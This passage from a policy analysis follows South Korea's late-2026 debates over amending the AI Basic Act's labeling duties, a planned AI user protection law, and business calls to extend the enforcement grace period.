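Park's proposal to define the technical means in the act itself is harder to support. Labeling technology changes quickly, so an act that named particular techniques could soon require an outdated one. The act could better address his concern about legal certainty by setting a general standard, for example that a mark must survive ordinary sharing, and leaving the techniques to the decree.

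### The ministry's study group and its hearing

At the end of March 2026, the science ministry set up a study group of about 50 people to work on improving the act. Its three divisions, for legal scholarship, industry and civil society, discuss the issues separately before the whole group meets to reconcile their views. A ZDNet Korea headline from that month listed deployers and deepfakes among the subjects under review.

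A separate team began turning the group's ideas into draft articles in September. The heads of the three divisions joined it, along with experts who could examine the text line by line, because the organizers thought written minutes would not convey everything the divisions meant. The National Information Society Agency, a state body that supports digital policy, handles the practical work. An official there said the team might write two or more versions of an article when the divisions disagreed sharply.

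Alternative versions would show the disagreements more clearly than a single compromise would, and would leave the hardest choices to the ministry and the Assembly. The definition of an operator is an obvious candidate for two versions, because civil society groups wanted to give more responsibility to businesses that use AI, while the industry wanted fewer and clearer duties.

The group had met 49 times by mid-November, ZDNet Korea reported. Its proposal mainly aims to revise the system that determines whom the act covers. The revision could bring in businesses that now count as users, such as the film company that orders de-aging, or it could only divide the present duties among developers and services, as Ahn's bill would. Only the first option would give anyone a duty toward audiences once the film leaves the de-aging service.

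The ministry planned to discuss the proposal at a public hearing in December 2026, but no outcome appears to have become public by December 8. A hearing would be an early step, since the Assembly still has to pass any change to the act. The ministry had aimed to pursue the reform in the fourth quarter of the year, but Article 31 is unlikely to be amended before January 22, 2027, the earliest the grace period can end.

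The government could act faster on some points, since it can exempt spelling correction or revise the guidelines without waiting for the Assembly.

### One act at the center

On November 6, 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee tried to bring order to AI legislation by giving priority to amending existing laws. Lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about the first 29 months of the current Assembly, compared with 170 in the four years of the previous one. That is about 4.7 times as many per month, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* ("Amending existing laws comes first in AI legislation").

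The committee adopted a framework for ministries to follow when they write or amend laws on AI. Under it, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act, another existing law or a decree before proposing a new law. Defense and national security are an exception because the AI Basic Act does not cover them. The committee also left room for a separate law on matters such as AI data centers. The framework aims to clarify existing standards for companies rather than add duties. It also says the government should legislate quickly if misuse of AI actually threatens people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing laws cannot deal with it.

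Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chair, said the framework should make the rules predictable for companies and let the public feel safe, the Electronic Times reported. These aims can conflict. Even if clearly written, a requirement for the film company to tell its audience about a de-aged actor would be a new duty, as would a requirement for platforms to preserve labels. Park Ji-yeon of Bae, Kim & Lee wanted to put the platform requirement in a separate law, but under the framework it would fit more naturally in an amendment to the Network Act.

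The framework guides the ministries and does not stop lawmakers from introducing whatever they like. The committee plans to check whether ministries follow it.

### A user protection law

The media commission plans a separate act to protect users of AI services delivered over networks. Ryu Shin-hwan, one of its members, announced the plan in September 2026. The act would include a right to refuse AI and a right to an explanation, according to the Electronic Times. The commission had worked on the idea with outside experts since 2024.

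A fuller outline came out on November 30, at a debate that iNews24 covered. It would sort AI services into four types (generative, conversational, relational and agent) and vary the duties by type and risk. A relational service is one built around an emotional bond, such as a chatbot that plays a character. Its operator would have to avoid designs that encourage dependence, and respond when a user seems at risk of suicide. An agent would need the user's confirmation before an important action. Companies that broke the law's prohibitions or ignored an order to correct a violation could face fines linked to their revenue, and some serious violations would be crimes.

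Most of this has little to do with labels. The clearest overlap is with advance notice, because Article 31(1) already requires a character chatbot to identify itself as AI. KISO, the industry body that reviews disputed posts, is also preparing voluntary guidelines for these chatbots that include the same disclosure. A company like Wrtn Technologies, which is helping to write the guidelines, could have to explain the same on-screen notice to the science ministry, the media commission and KISO.

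Ko Eun-seop, a lawyer at Wrtn, argued for trying voluntary rules first and then making only the necessary ones law. Ko also wanted the various rules merged instead of more being added. Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association worried that a service might be held responsible for technical features that only the model's developer can change. Companies make the same complaint about watermarks.

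Kwon Eun-jung, the Gachon University law professor who leads the work on the bill, took nearly the opposite view, arguing that scattered laws would burden companies and still fail to protect people, so users needed one coherent set of rules. To prevent duplication, the new law would take priority on user protection, and companies would not have to repeat equivalent measures they had already taken under another law. The law would set minimum duties and leave technical details to government-approved industry codes.

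The priority rule could work well for the chatbot's notice, since one sentence at the start can satisfy both laws. It would be harder to apply if the two regulators disagreed about what notice is enough. The science ministry accepts a notice in the terms of use, but a regulator concerned with emotional dependence might reasonably want regular reminders in the chat. The law would have to specify which regulator decides.

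The plan also does not fit well with the November 6 framework, which gives amending existing laws priority over passing new ones. The Seoul Shinmun described the framework as a way to prevent AI laws from overlapping and conflicting. The commission's best answer is the framework's provision for threats to life and basic rights. That provision suits chatbots that harm vulnerable teenagers, but it would hardly justify a second set of labeling rules.

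None of these proposals will affect companies by January. The commission was still gathering opinions around the start of December, and a prosecutor at the debate expected the ministries to take several years to agree.

### Whether to extend the grace period

On December 8, 2026, the Korea Enterprises Federation announced that it had asked the government to extend the grace period, which could end as early as January 2027. The Electronic Times reported that the request was one of 169 proposals on regulation that the federation sent to the finance ministry, the Office for Government Policy Coordination and a presidential committee on regulatory reform.

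The federation wants the government to clarify the act before punishing companies. It considers the criteria for the transparency duty unclear and points out that the ministry has not settled the detailed notice on the responsibilities of high-impact AI operators.

Its strongest point is that the ministry is still rewriting the rules on whom the act covers, so a company could spend money on compliance in January and find in the summer that the duty falls on another company. A developer that supplies only models is in the worst position, because the guidelines currently place no duty on it but Ahn's bill would require it to add a watermark.

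For many companies, though, the likely changes would undo little of their compliance work. A chatbot that tells people it is AI would satisfy both the current Korean rule and the EU rule, and no current bill would remove that duty. An app that visibly marks lifelike pictures would also meet the requirement for services in Ahn's bill. The companies most likely to have to redo work are those that rely only on a hidden label and a message, and those that label light edits that Kim's bill would exempt.

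Some preparation does not depend on the criteria. 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* ("Our company needs to draw an 'AI map'"), a column by a lawyer at Hwawoo, advises companies to begin by listing every AI system they use, including tools that employees have adopted without permission. The list should record each system's purpose and whether outsiders use it. Companies can make this list by January regardless of how Article 31 is worded.

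Civic groups objected that the first delay let companies ignore the duties with little to fear, and a second delay would strengthen that objection. Companies that paid for proper labels would also keep competing with companies that had not, and the ministry would learn less about which parts of the rule fail in practice.

The end of the grace period would also be less severe than the federation's warning suggests. A company can be fined for a missing label only after it has received an order, so one with a reasonable but mistaken view of what counts as a deepfake could change its label first. A missing advance notice could lead to a fine without such an order, but that duty is the easiest to meet.

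This suggests a narrower delay than the one the federation wants. In January, the ministry could start enforcing the duties to give advance notice and to label clearly lifelike output. It could delay enforcement for light editing and for developers that supply only models until the Assembly has decided about them. Companies would then know which duties were certain.

The government had not announced a decision when the federation published its request, six weeks before the earliest date on which fines could begin.
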